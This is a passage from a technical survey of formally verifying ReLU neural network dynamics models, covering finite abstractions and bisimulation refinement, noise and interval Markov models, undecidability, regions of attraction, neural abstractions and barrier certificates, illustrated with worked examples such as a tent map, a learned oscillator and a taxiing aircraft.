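If u is a control that an engineer can choose, one input must work for every state in the cell, because the finite model does not know which state it is in. The 2012 framework handles this by grouping inputs. For each cell, it first finds the inputs that keep all of the cell's states in the domain, then puts two inputs in the same group if they allow the same set of next cells. With the cells [0, 0.5] and (0.5, 1], the example gives:

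| Cell | Inputs | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | −1 to 0 | [0, 0.5] |
| [0, 0.5] | above 0, up to 0.5 | both |
| (0.5, 1] | −1 to −0.5 | [0, 0.5] |
| (0.5, 1] | between −0.5 and 0 | both |
| (0.5, 1] | exactly 0 | (0.5, 1] |

Each group of inputs becomes one of the controller's choices in a game. After the controller picks a group, an adversary picks any of the allowed next cells, and a strategy that always wins on the graph also works for the model. Yordanov and colleagues keep a group only if it contains a ball of a set radius, so that an input applied with a small error still falls in the same group. That rule discards the last row, which contains the only input that is certain to keep the state in (0.5, 1].

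Pola and Di Benedetto label each arrow with all the inputs that produce it from at least one state in the starting region. This condition is easier to satisfy, but it doesn't guarantee that an input in the label makes the move from every state in that region. For example, their label for the move from [0, 0.5] to (0.5, 1] would include u = 1, which takes 0 to 1 but takes 0.5 out of the domain.

Both approaches need more than LPs. The states from which some input reaches a target form a projection of a polyhedron in the joint state-input space, and eliminating one variable from m inequalities can leave about m²/4 inequalities. Requiring the input to work against every disturbance also adds a universal quantifier over disturbances. Vincent and Schwager handle this with two set differences and two projections per time step, which can turn one polyhedron into a union of many. None of this is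 necessary if a fixed ReLU controller chooses the input u.

### Noise

Suppose the next state is f(x) + w, where w is a random disturbance. If w lies in a polytope, the arrow test stays exact, and the LP gains n unknowns for w. A bound ε on the network's prediction error can be handled the same way, with w ranging over [−ε, ε] in each coordinate. Belta points out that uncertainty in the matrices is harder to handle, because preimages can no longer be computed and one has to enclose the images. The weights of a trained network are known, so this problem arises only if one puts the uncertainty in the network's slopes.

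Gaussian noise is unbounded and can move any state anywhere. The graph would then have every arrow, so its arrows need probabilities. From a state x in Pᵢ, the probability of landing in the polytope Pⱼ is the integral over Pⱼ of the noise density centred at Cᵢx + dᵢ. Because this probability changes with x, the arrow from Pᵢ to Pⱼ is labelled with the interval from its lowest to its highest value over Pᵢ.

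A finite model of this kind in which a controller chooses actions is an interval Markov decision process. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2022) builds one for neural network models, and *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) builds one for systems whose equations are unknown, using samples and a limit on how fast f can change. In the 2025 paper, an adversary may pick a new probability from the interval at every visit to a cell. This is necessary because a trajectory can return to the same cell in a different state.

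The affine map helps to compute the interval because it gives the exact polytope over which the centre of the noise ranges as x ranges over the cell. For Gaussian noise and a convex target, the logarithm of the probability of landing in the target is a concave function of the centre, so the lowest probability occurs at a corner of the polytope and a standard concave maximisation finds the highest. Each probability still requires an integral over a polytopic target, which in several dimensions usually has to be bounded numerically.

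Exact bounds can still be uninformative. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to the tent, the centre ranges over [0, 0.75] from L, and the probability of landing in R ranges from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.988. The interval from R is the same because the centre has the same range. Each endpoint is the true probability for some state, and the interval is wide only because the cells are large.

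*Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives only upper bounds on the transition probabilities between cells of a polytopic partition. These are enough to compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within k steps, but the result can be loose. In the tent example, the upper bounds for moving from L to L and from L to R are both 0.988, so they sum to almost 2. An interval model avoids this double counting by requiring the probabilities out of each cell to sum to 1.

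## Can the regions be refined until the finite model is exact?

The two-cell graph of the tent network allows the spurious path L, R, L, L because different states in one cell move to different cells. Refinement splits such cells into smaller ones. If it produces a partition in which all states in each cell move to the same cells, the partition is a bisimulation and no spurious paths remain. A claim in linear temporal logic then holds on the graph exactly when it holds for the dynamics model, so a violation on the graph is also a violation in the model.

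### Splitting cells by preimages

The bisimulation algorithm starts from the activation regions, cut along the unsafe set and every other set in the specification. It looks for two cells P and P′ such that some states of P move into P′ and others do not, so P ∩ Pre(P′) is neither empty nor all of P. It splits P into P ∩ Pre(P′) and the rest, and repeats until no such pair exists.

For a PWA map, every step is an operation on polyhedra. The inequalities in the arrow test from P to P′ define exactly the new cell P ∩ Pre(P′), so the cell is nonempty whenever the LP finds an arrow. One more LP per inequality of P′ shows whether the new cell is all of P.

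The rest of P is usually not convex, and slicing it into convex pieces would add cells. Yordanov, Batt and Belta avoid this by using the fact that the model is deterministic. Each state has only one next state, so the preimages of different cells don't overlap, and P divides into one convex piece for each arrow that leaves it. Each piece keeps the C and d of its region.

The graph of a deterministic model is exact if and only if every cell has exactly one arrow. If a cell has arrows to two different cells, some state x in it moves to the first and some state y moves to the second. Since y has only one next state, it cannot also move to the first, so the partition is not a bisimulation. Conversely, if every cell has a single arrow, all states in a cell move to the same cell, so the partition is a bisimulation.

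The seven-region network passes this test after two rounds. Each round splits every cell along the preimages of all current cells. With half-open cells on the square with corners (±2, ±2), the network's graph has 13 arrows, so the first round produces 13 cells. For example, the region (on, on, on) splits into three parts. States with |x₁ − x₂| < 1 move to the triangle, and the states on either side of that strip move to (on, off, off) or (off, on, off). The second round separates the lines x₁ − x₂ = ±1 from the parts beyond them, which gives 15 cells with one arrow each, so a third round changes nothing.

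Four of the 15 cells are line segments, which are needed because the model maps whole regions onto them. One is the part of the horizontal axis with 1 < x₁ ≤ 2. Its states move below the axis, return to it one step later, and approach the point (1, 0) without reaching it. In the exact graph, this motion is a loop of two cells from which no other cell is reachable.

### The tent network, round by round

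The tent network starts with the cells L = [0, 1/2] and R = (1/2, 1]. The first round cuts them where f(x) = 1/2, at 1/3 and 2/3. The second round cuts where f(x) equals 1/3 or 2/3, at 2/9, 4/9, 5/9 and 7/9. The third round adds six cuts instead of eight, because f never exceeds 0.75 and so never reaches 7/9.

| Round | Cells | Arrows | Cells with one arrow | Composed network with the same pieces |
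|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | f |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | f² |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 2 | f³ |
| 3 | 14 | 24 | 4 | f⁴ |
| 4 | 24 | 38 | 10 | f⁵ |

The four-cell graph still allows L, R, L, L through the path from (1/3, 1/2] to [2/3, 1], then to [0, 1/3], where it stays for one more step. Each of the first two arrows matches a real transition, but no state follows both in turn. States in (1/3, 1/2] reach at most 0.75, while only states from 7/9 ≈ 0.78 upwards move into [0, 1/3]. The second round of refinement cuts at 7/9. In the eight-cell graph, the only arrow from [4/9, 1/2] goes to [2/3, 7/9). Every state there moves to a point in L above 1/3 and then to R, so the graph no longer allows L, R, L, L.

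Some longer spurious paths remain. The eight-cell graph allows 40 label sequences of length six, but the model can follow only 38 of them. One of the two spurious sequences is L, R, L, R, R, L. The 14-cell graph also allows it, and the 24-cell graph is the first that does not.

The last column of the table holds for any ReLU dynamics model whose only cuts are its own region borders. After k rounds, two states share a cell if their trajectories are in the same activation region now and at each of the next k steps. In the network that composes k + 1 copies of f, the activation pattern of each copy's neurons identifies the region the trajectory is in at that step. The cells after k rounds are therefore the activation regions of this network. On the tent they are also its linear regions, because the slope changes sign at every cut.

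A program can obtain the refined cells either by splitting cells or by enumerating the regions of the composed network. Either way, after k rounds the graph allows exactly the real label sequences of length k + 2, and only longer sequences can be spurious. However, the number of regions grows with the number of steps. The learned oscillator that Vincent and Schwager composed with itself ten times already had 33,946 regions.

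### Why the tent never finishes

A bisimulation of the tent needs a separate cell for every state, so it cannot be finite. Suppose two different states shared a cell. Since each cell has one outgoing arrow, their trajectories would pass through the same cells forever, and both states would be on the same straight piece of f at every step. Each piece has slope 1.5 or −1.5, so the distance between the states would grow by a factor of 1.5 per step and eventually exceed 1. This is impossible because both trajectories stay in [0, 1].

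Counting label sequences leads to the same conclusion. In a finite graph with one arrow per cell, each cell starts exactly one infinite sequence, so K cells produce at most K sequences. But f applied k times has slopes of magnitude 1.5ᵏ and values between 0 and 1, so each of its pieces is at most 1.5⁻ᵏ wide. It therefore has at least 1.5ᵏ pieces, so the number of label sequences grows without limit as k increases.

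None of the seven maps in the two-variable example increases distances, which helps to explain why that refinement stops. In general, this property doesn't guarantee that refinement stops. For example, a rotation of the plane by an irrational fraction of a full turn preserves all distances, but if the initial cells are two half-planes that meet in a line through the centre, every round adds a cut at a new angle and the algorithm runs forever.

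### What no algorithm can decide

Some ReLU dynamics models have no finite bisimulation. No other method can settle every safety question about the whole class either, because these models can simulate any computer program.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that networks that feed their output back as input can simulate any Turing machine. Their networks use the saturated-linear activation σ(z), which is 0 for z below 0, z between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. Since σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), each of these networks is also a ReLU dynamics model.

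The proof has to store an unlimited memory in a fixed number of state variables. It keeps a stack of bits, on which a program can only add, read or remove the top bit, as a single fraction q in base 4. A bit 0 becomes the digit 1 and a bit 1 becomes the digit 3. The stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Each stack operation is then a small piece of network:

- **Reading the top bit:** σ(4q − 2). For 13/16 this is σ(1.25) = 1. If the top bit is 0, q is below 1/2 and the result is 0.
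- **Removing it:** 4q − 2·top − 1. This turns 13/16 into 1/4, the stack that holds only the bit 0.
- **Adding a bit b:** q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.

Two stacks that meet at the reading head can represent the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A few more neurons track which instruction comes next. The machine halts exactly when the network's state enters a certain polytope, so a general method for deciding whether trajectories enter polytopes would also decide whether programs halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Siegelmann and Sontag built one fixed network of 886 neurons that can run any program encoded in its starting state.

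Two state variables are enough to make the question undecidable. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with Low-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, simulate Turing machines with continuous PWA maps of the plane. Every such map can be written with affine functions, maxima and minima, so a ReLU network can compute it exactly. Whether the question is decidable for maps of one variable is a long-standing open problem.

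Given a ReLU network f with two or more state variables, a starting state x₀ and a polytope U, all with rational coefficients, the undecidable problem is whether the trajectory from x₀ ever enters U. With a limit of T steps, a program can answer the question by computing the T states in exact fractions. Without a limit, simulation will still eventually detect any trajectory that enters U, but no algorithm can confirm every case in which the trajectory stays outside U.

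The same limit applies to finite abstractions. A program could list all finite partitions into polyhedra with rational coefficients, build each one's graph exactly, and search it for a path to U, while simulating the trajectory in parallel. If every safe model had a partition that proves it safe, this program would always stop with the right answer, which contradicts undecidability. So some ReLU dynamics models are safe from a given state, but no finite polyhedral abstraction, however fine, can prove it.

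Stability is similarly hard to decide. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1999) showed in *Complexity of Stability and Controllability of Elementary Hybrid Systems* that deciding stability is NP-hard even for systems with only two half-spaces and a linear map on each. With three co-authors, they proved in *Deciding Stability and Mortality of Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems* (2001) that no algorithm can decide whether all trajectories of a PWA map with two or more state variables converge to the origin. The 2001 theorem covers maps that may be discontinuous at the borders between pieces, whereas ReLU networks are continuous.

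These theorems rule out a method that works for every model, but they imply little about any particular trained model. The simulations also depend on unlimited precision, because they store all their memory in the digits of a few numbers. A model that runs in 64-bit arithmetic has finitely many states, so its safety is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to search.

### Stopping when the question is settled

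Many questions can be answered without a bisimulation. The three-cell graph of the tent is enough to prove that no trajectory starting below 0.8 ever enters [0.8, 1], even though the first two cells have two arrows each. Yordanov, Batt and Belta therefore check the specification after every round of refinement instead of waiting for the algorithm to end.

Their method checks both the formula and its negation from each cell. If either one holds on every path from a cell, it holds for every state there, and the method never splits or checks that cell again. It splits each remaining cell once per round, so that refinement does not concentrate in one place before the limit on rounds is reached.

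They tested it on the model of two genes that switch each other off. The state is the pair of protein concentrations, and the model has nine rectangular regions. Two of the rectangles each contain a stable equilibrium, with one gene fully active and the other almost silent. They asked which starting concentrations lead to which equilibrium. With a limit of 30 rounds, the computation took less than 30 minutes on a 2007-era desktop computer and determined the outcome for most of the domain. The cells along the boundary between the two outcomes stayed undecided, and most of the computation went into splitting them.

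More rounds of refinement would narrow this strip but probably not eliminate it. States on the boundary lead to neither equilibrium, and the closer a state starts to the boundary, the longer it takes to move away. The published matrix for the middle rectangle has eigenvalues of about 1.57 and 0.26, so it stretches one direction at about the same rate as the tent map.

*Formal Analysis of Piecewise Affine Systems through Formula-Guided Refinement* (Yordanov, Tůmová and colleagues, 2010) gives the condition a partition must meet to decide a single formula. Within each cell, the formula must hold for all states or for none, even if those states move to different cells. The three-cell partition of the tent map meets this condition for the formula "never enter [0.8, 1]". The condition is weaker than bisimulation, since every bisimulation meets it for every formula.

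The tool translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the sequence of cell labels and accepts the sequences that satisfy the formula. It then searches pairs consisting of a cell and an automaton state. Every path from some pairs leads to acceptance, and no path from others does, so only the cells in the remaining pairs need splitting. The same cell may need splitting in one pair but not in another, because what must still happen to satisfy the formula depends on what has already happened. The tool does not split cells whose largest inscribed circle has a radius below a set limit, which guarantees that it stops.

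On the two-gene model, the 2010 method took less than 20 seconds for both equilibria, with a minimum radius of 2 on a domain about 100 wide, but left a strip unsettled. The times are not a fair comparison of the two algorithms, because one run stopped at a minimum cell size and the other after a number of rounds. Still, they suggest that most of the earlier half hour was spent on a narrow strip. Yordanov and Belta's *Formal Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* applies alternating refinement and checking to two synthetic gene networks.

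All these examples have two state variables and fewer than a dozen initial regions. The refinement steps would work the same way on the regions of a trained network, but none of these papers tests them on thousands of initial cells.

### Models whose refinement does end

Mirzazad-Barijough and Lee (2011), in *Finite-State Simulations and Bisimulations for Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, give conditions that one can check before refining. They use the cells of the tent example in general form, with each cell containing the states that pass through the same regions over the next L steps. Two conditions limit how often a trajectory can change regions inside a bounded polyhedron that it never leaves:

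1. Every move from one region to another covers at least a distance γ.
2. There is a fixed direction in which every move makes progress of at least ε times its length.

If the polyhedron has width w in that direction, a trajectory can change regions at most w/(εγ) times. The refinement then ends if there is a number m such that any state that stays in its region for m steps stays there forever. The number of rounds is at most m times the number of region changes.

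Their example has four vertical strips in a box. States in the first three strips move right by at least 1 per step, and states in the last strip stay where they are. The formula allows up to 20 region changes, so the refinement takes at most 20 rounds, but in this example it ends after two.

The second condition is the hard one to satisfy. It holds for a model whose state always moves in one direction, such as a tank that only drains, but fails for a pendulum that swings back and forth. It also fails for the tent map, which moves 0.2 to the right and 0.9 to the left.

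The sequence of partitions can still be informative when refinement doesn't end. Mirzazad-Barijough and Lee use it to find the states from which a PWA system is stable, in a strong sense that includes small disturbances of the starting state. If one bounded region has the origin in its interior and a linear map that contracts towards the origin, the set of states they can prove stable grows with L and in the limit covers all of the space on which the system is stable. In an example with five regions, the initial graph is enough to decide stability for four of them, and two further rounds of refinement reduce the undecided part of the fifth to a thin tube.

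### Working outwards from a target set

Another way to make refinement end is to use stability. Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012), in *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, consider a single linear map x′ = Ax whose trajectories all converge to the origin. Their method requires a polyhedral Lyapunov function V, where V(x) is the largest absolute value among the entries of Lx for a fixed matrix L, and V(x′) ≤ ρV(x) for some fixed ρ < 1. The states with V(x) at most a given number then form a polytope. Every stable linear system has such a function, and they compute one with an existing algorithm.

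The polytopes, each 1/ρ times the size of the last, cut the domain into nested rings around a target set at the centre. A state in one ring always moves to a ring further in or to the target set, so the algorithm can start at the target and work outwards. When it reaches a ring, it has already finished all the cells that states in this ring can move to, so it cuts the ring along the preimages of those cells and never has to return to it. The number of rings is finite, so the algorithm ends.

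The model treats the target set as one cell and does not describe behavior inside it. In the published example, with two state variables, ρ = 0.94 and 11 polytopes around the target, the algorithm produced 320 cells in three minutes on a 2011 laptop. The target set is about half as wide as the domain in every direction, so it covers roughly a quarter of the area. A smaller target would need more rings and more cells.

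*Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (Aydin Gol, Ding and colleagues, 2012) extends this to systems with several linear maps, any of which may apply at any step. One Lyapunov function must now work for all of the maps. The paper's example uses the same domain, target set and Lyapunov function, but two matrices instead of one. Building the exact model took two hours and produced 9,677 cells, about 30 times as many as before. Finding a switching strategy and checking a specification then took two minutes. The exact model was also used to compute the largest set of starting states that satisfy the specification, both when a controller picks the matrix and when the choice is arbitrary.

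A trained ReLU network does not fit either setting directly, because its maps have constant terms d and the state determines which map applies. But the argument only requires that V shrink by a fixed factor outside the target set and that no trajectory leave the target set. If a ReLU dynamics model has a polyhedral function V with these properties, the same outward procedure ends with an exact finite model, since the preimage of a polyhedron is still a finite union of polyhedra. Checking a proposed V on the regions takes only LPs. Finding such a V is harder, and models without a single region of attraction, such as the two-gene switch, have no such V with a small target set.

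### Accepting a known error

The remaining option is to give up exactness and control the error. Pola and Di Benedetto alternate between splitting cells by preimages, as the bisimulation algorithm does, and cutting every cell until its diameter has shrunk by a chosen factor. The distance between the PWA system and its finite model is at most the largest cell diameter, so the models converge to the system whether or not a finite bisimulation exists. Because the cutting step ignores the dynamics, the method can miss a finite bisimulation that the bisimulation algorithm alone would find.

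They tested the method on a system with two state variables, four regions and a control input. The specification was to go from one region to another while avoiding a third, and then return:

| Round | Cells | Arrows | Largest diameter | Time (seconds) | Share of domain with a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 30 | 3 | 0.36 | 42% |
| 2 | 48 | 166 | 2 | 2.4 | 54% |
| 3 | 172 | 814 | 1.5 | 29 | 63% |
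| 4 | 564 | 4,847 | 1 | 408 | 74% |

Over three rounds, the error bound fell by a factor of three, while the number of cells rose by a factor of 40 and the computing time by a factor of about 1,100. The final bound is 1, which is large for a domain of width 6. Each extra round still enlarged the set of states with a working controller. The first two rounds did not yield a way to complete the final return from the goal region.

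## What has been verified region by region, and how large were the models?

The refinement examples all started from a few regions written by hand. Trained networks have many more, and the studies that enumerate those regions mostly use them to compute sets of states, such as all the states that converge to an equilibrium or all the states a controller can keep inside a domain. Like a graph, such a set can be used to prove claims about all future time, and it is computed with the same preimage step that refinement uses.

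### A learned oscillator

The van der Pol oscillator has two state variables, and its trajectories settle into one repeating cycle. In reversed time, the cycle repels nearby states, and every trajectory that starts inside it approaches an equilibrium at the origin. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict this reversed motion 0.1 seconds ahead. The network has 248 regions, while the one-layer formula gives 821 for 40 neurons in the whole plane.

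They then computed a region of attraction, a set of states that all converge to the same equilibrium:

1. In each region, solve (I − C)x = d. A solution inside the region is a fixed point, and it is stable if every eigenvalue of C has magnitude below 1.
2. Around the stable fixed point, find a polytope that the region's affine map sends into itself and whose states all converge. Shrink it until it fits inside the region. This is the seed.
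3. Compute the states that reach the seed within T steps. All of them converge too.

The preimage of a set S consists of one piece, Pᵢ ∩ Pre(S), for each region Pᵢ that can reach S. The bisimulation algorithm would cut the same pieces, but this program keeps only those that lead to the seed and never builds a graph. It can stop after any number of steps because the set computed at each step is a valid region of attraction.

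As T rose from 5 to 30 steps, the set grew towards the cycle of the true oscillator. The proof covers only the network. Vincent and Schwager checked the agreement with the true system by plotting the oscillator's cycle around the computed set.

They obtained each T-step set directly by joining T copies of the network end to end. Ten copies have 400 neurons and 33,946 regions, 137 times as many as one copy. Widening a single layer with two inputs from 40 to 400 neurons multiplies the number of regions by about 98, so composing this model adds only somewhat more regions. The number of pieces grows much faster for the steep tent t, doubling at every step.

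### Why an invertible model needs less searching

A homeomorphism is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. Continuous maps keep connected sets connected, so if f is a homeomorphism, the preimage of a connected set is connected. The marching search can then start in a region that meets the preimage and move on only from regions that also meet it, because the preimage has no detached pieces to miss.

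The tent network shows why the search needs this property. Its preimage of [0.3, 0.6] is made up of two separate intervals, [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8], so a search that stopped at the edge of the first would miss the second.

Vincent and Schwager use a known theorem on PWA maps to test whether a map is a homeomorphism. For each r from 1 to n, the program computes the determinant of the top-left r × r block of every region's matrix C. The map is a homeomorphism if, for each r, these determinants have the same nonzero sign in every region. With two state variables, the test needs only the top-left entry and the determinant of each C. The tent network fails the test because its slopes are 1.5 and −1.5, and the seven-region network fails because four of its matrices are singular.

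The full determinant alone would not be enough. Consider

g(x) = (|x₁| − |x₂|, |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|),

which a ReLU layer of eight neurons can compute, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The determinant of C is 2 in every region of g, but g(x) = g(−x), so the map is two-to-one. The test rejects it because the top-left entry is 1 where x₁ is positive and −1 where x₁ is negative.

The test can also reject a genuine homeomorphism. A quarter turn of the plane is one, but its top-left entry is zero.

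The oscillator model and the model of the camera-steered aircraft both passed, although neither was trained to do so. Vincent and Schwager call the result surprising. A short time step probably helps, because if the state changes little in one step, C is close to the identity matrix and all its top-left determinants are close to 1.

A composition of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism, so checking the 248 matrices of the one-step model was enough for the ten-step network too. The search then visited 2,735 of the 33,946 regions and took one minute instead of 16.

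Passing the test also helps a finite abstraction, because every C is then invertible and the model cannot flatten a whole region onto a border. But a preimage that is connected in the whole space may fall into separate pieces inside a bounded domain, and the shortcut may miss some of them. Missing a piece makes a region of attraction smaller but leaves it correct, whereas a graph that lacks the corresponding arrow is unsound.

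### A pendulum and an aircraft

In the pendulum model with 217 regions, the torque can reach 5 newton-metres in either direction, about half the torque from gravity when the pendulum is horizontal. Vincent and Schwager looked for a control invariant set, in which every state has some torque that keeps the next state in the set.

They passed the regions to MPT3, a Matlab toolbox for PWA systems. It starts with the whole domain and repeatedly removes the states from which every torque leads out of the remaining set. If a step removes nothing, the remaining set is control invariant. This procedure is not guaranteed to end, but here it did after 61 steps and ten hours.

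The result is a union of 958 polyhedra in three separate parts. In the middle part, the torque can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. In the two outer parts, the torque is too weak to bring the pendulum back upright but can still keep it from passing through its lowest point, which the domain forbids.

The computation took ten hours despite the small number of regions because of the projections that eliminate the torque. The number of regions is therefore a poor guide to computing time for a model with control inputs.

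The model of the camera-steered aircraft has no free input. It describes an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, up to 5 metres from the centre line and with a heading error of up to 15 degrees, in time steps of 0.2 seconds. After the 44-hour enumeration of the 93,298 regions, Vincent and Schwager solved for the fixed points and found two stable and one unstable. The modelled aircraft can therefore settle in two steady positions, depending on where it starts.

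They computed a region of attraction for each stable point, going back 51 steps, or about ten seconds. Together the two regions contain 13,805 polyhedra. This was feasible because they searched only connected preimages, took one-step preimages repeatedly instead of composing the network 51 times, and merged polyhedra after each step.

The more common way to find a region of attraction is to look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory. Vincent and Schwager estimate that one existing method would need a linear program with about 400,000 variables for this model. Earlier methods for piecewise-affine systems had handled around a thousand regions.

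Vincent and Schwager also timed two general-purpose verifiers on the collision-warning networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons. On the two networks that satisfy the property, their marching method took 20 and 32 seconds, Marabou took 40 and 54 seconds, and Reluplex took 231 and 366 seconds. These networks issue warnings and do not predict a next state, so the comparison covers only the search through regions.

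### Regions as modes of a hybrid automaton

In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe want to verify a known nonlinear system ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, so they train a small ReLU network N to imitate f. They use the regions of N as the modes of a hybrid automaton, a finite graph in which each node, or mode, has its own differential equation.

The solver dReal, which can prove inequalities about nonlinear functions, then searches the domain for a state where the error ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ exceeds a chosen bound ε. If it finds one, training resumes with that state added to the data. If it proves that none exists, every trajectory of the original system also satisfies ẋ = N(x) + d, where the disturbance d = f(x) − N(x) is no larger than ε. A safety proof for the network under all disturbances up to ε therefore holds for the original system.

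Since N is affine on each region, the last step can use SpaceEx, a verifier for hybrid automata with affine dynamics. It encloses all the states that the system can reach within a time limit. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe compared the whole procedure with Flow*, a mature tool that approximates the nonlinear equation directly with polynomials:

| System | State variables | Neurons per layer | Regions | Neural abstraction | Flow* |
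|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 10, 16 | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 14, 14 | 12 | 308 s | failed (1,034 s) |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 s | failed |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | failed |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12, 10 | 32 | 59 s | failed |

The last three equations contain a root such as √x, whose slope is infinite at zero, and Flow* needs finite derivatives. On the exponential system, its error bounds grew too large before the end of the run. Where Flow* succeeded, it was 3.5 to 165 times faster. All six proofs cover one to two seconds of motion, whereas a safe graph covers unlimited time.

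The region counts are far below what the one-layer formula gives, probably because many borders miss the small box that serves as the domain. For the jet engine's 26 neurons, the formula gives 352 regions in the whole plane, and the domain contains 8. The other systems with more than one variable have between 5 and 34 times fewer regions than the formula gives. The method needs few regions because tools for hybrid automata seldom handle models with more than about a hundred modes.

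An older approach cuts the domain into equal triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and interpolates f between the corners. For the jet engine, 8 triangles gave an error bound of 1.33, while networks with 9 regions on average gave 0.11. With 128 triangles the bound was 0.083, and networks with 61 regions averaged 0.058.

The networks' advantage shrinks as the number of pieces grows. Quadrupling the number of triangles divides the triangulation's bound by four, but going from 9 to 61 regions only halved the networks' bound. If both trends continued, the triangulation would have the smaller bound from a few hundred pieces on.

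The comparison is also uneven because the triangles' bound comes from a general formula that may overstate their true error, while each attempt to tighten the networks' bound was limited to 300 seconds. The networks did better on the steam governor, which has three variables. Their error bound was 0.18 with an average of 236 regions, compared with 0.89 for the older method with 192 pieces.

In *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) applied the method to a system of water tanks with six state variables. Their networks had 16 neurons and 16 regions on average. A run took 426 seconds on average, with 102 for training and 323 for proving the error bound. Computing the reachable states over one second of motion took 0.26 seconds. Three runs exceeded the 30-minute limit.

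Five of the six tank equations are already linear, so the network has to be nonlinear for only one variable. The proven error bounds are still large, adding up to 1.30 over the six coordinates, an average of about 0.22, while no coordinate changes faster than 1 per second in a domain of width 1. To reduce this error, Edwards and colleagues have the solver prove a separate, often much smaller bound for each region.

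One of the systems tested was a neural ODE, a learned network that outputs the rate of change of the state. It had two state variables and three layers of tanh neurons, so it had no affine regions. ReLU networks with five neurons approximated it using six regions on average, with a total error bound of 0.20. The whole procedure took 18 seconds, compared with 205 seconds for Flow* on the tanh network. Region-based verification can therefore be applied to smooth networks, with a known error bound.

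That result depended on affine pieces. With networks whose output is constant on each region, Edwards and colleagues needed 63 regions on average and still had an error bound of 1.83.

### Checking a barrier only where it is zero

A barrier certificate proves safety for all time without a graph. It is a function h that is non-negative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and no trajectory can leave the set where h ≥ 0. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues check certificates that are ReLU networks. The system is described by a known equation ẋ = f(x).

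Inside one region, h(x) = w·x + b, so h changes along a trajectory at the rate w·f(x). A continuous trajectory can leave the safe set only through a point where h = 0. Under mild assumptions on h, Ren and colleagues prove that no trajectory leaves the safe set if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at all such points, in every region that the surface h = 0 properly crosses.

Their program therefore enumerates only those regions. It finds the first one by bisecting a segment between two points where h has opposite signs, then moves to neighboring regions by crossing only the facets that the surface meets. For a linear system, checking each region takes one LP. For a nonlinear system, the program first searches for a violation numerically and, if it finds none, calls dReal to prove that none exists.

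The method settled all 24 certificates tested across four systems, confirming 17 and refuting 7. The 2023 method used for comparison confirmed five and either returned no verdict or ran out of memory on the others. It also has to examine every combination of regions that meet at a point of the surface, which means 2ᵐ − 1 combinations for m regions.

Running times rise steeply with the number of neurons. For a linear system with four state variables and a certificate with one hidden layer, the run took 10 seconds with 16 neurons, 88 seconds with 32 and 2.8 hours with 48. From 32 to 48 neurons, the number of regions given by the one-layer formula grows by a factor of 5 and the running time by a factor of 113, so the number of regions does not explain the increase.

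The number of state variables matters even more. With three variables, the program took 5.5 hours to confirm a certificate with 192 neurons. With six, it took as long to confirm one with a single layer of 20 neurons, which has at most 60,460 regions.

For a discrete-time dynamics model, checking only the boundary h = 0 is not enough, because the state can jump across it without touching it. The program must search the whole safe set to check that h(f(x)) ≥ 0 for every state with h(x) ≥ 0. If f and h are both ReLU networks, h(f(x)) is also a ReLU network, and the program searches the activation regions of this composed network.

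### Basin boundaries in recurrent networks

The discrete-time models with the most state variables come from work on recurrent networks, which feed their output back as input. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, study such networks after training them on recorded or simulated motion. When a model has two stable states, a boundary separates the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other. This boundary is typically the stable manifold of a saddle, which is the set of states that converge to the saddle. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others.

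Near the saddle, the stable manifold is flat, and the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 span it. To extend it, the algorithm samples points on the flat piece and applies the inverse of f, which carries some of them into other regions. In each new region, it fits a flat or curved piece to the points that arrived there, then repeats the process from those regions.

The inverse must exist, so Eisenmann and colleagues penalize negative determinants of C during training. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions made nearly all the determinants positive. Determinants of the same sign do not guarantee invertibility for networks with a separate hidden layer, although Eisenmann and colleagues treat them as sufficient and also use such networks. For example, the map g has this form and its determinants are all 2, but it is two-to-one.

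The models of standard test systems are small, with two state variables and 10 neurons for the Duffing oscillator and three variables and 20 neurons for the Lorenz system. Two other models have 15 and 25 state variables, but each contains only six ReLU neurons. Their other units are linear, so each state space has only 2⁶ = 64 regions.

The 25-variable model imitates the membrane voltage of a cortical neuron. It has a stable resting state and a repeating 38-step cycle that corresponds to regular firing. The computed boundary between the two lies about 1.2 from the resting state and 2.3 from the lowest point of the cycle. A small disturbance is therefore more likely to start the firing from rest than to stop it at the cycle's lowest point.

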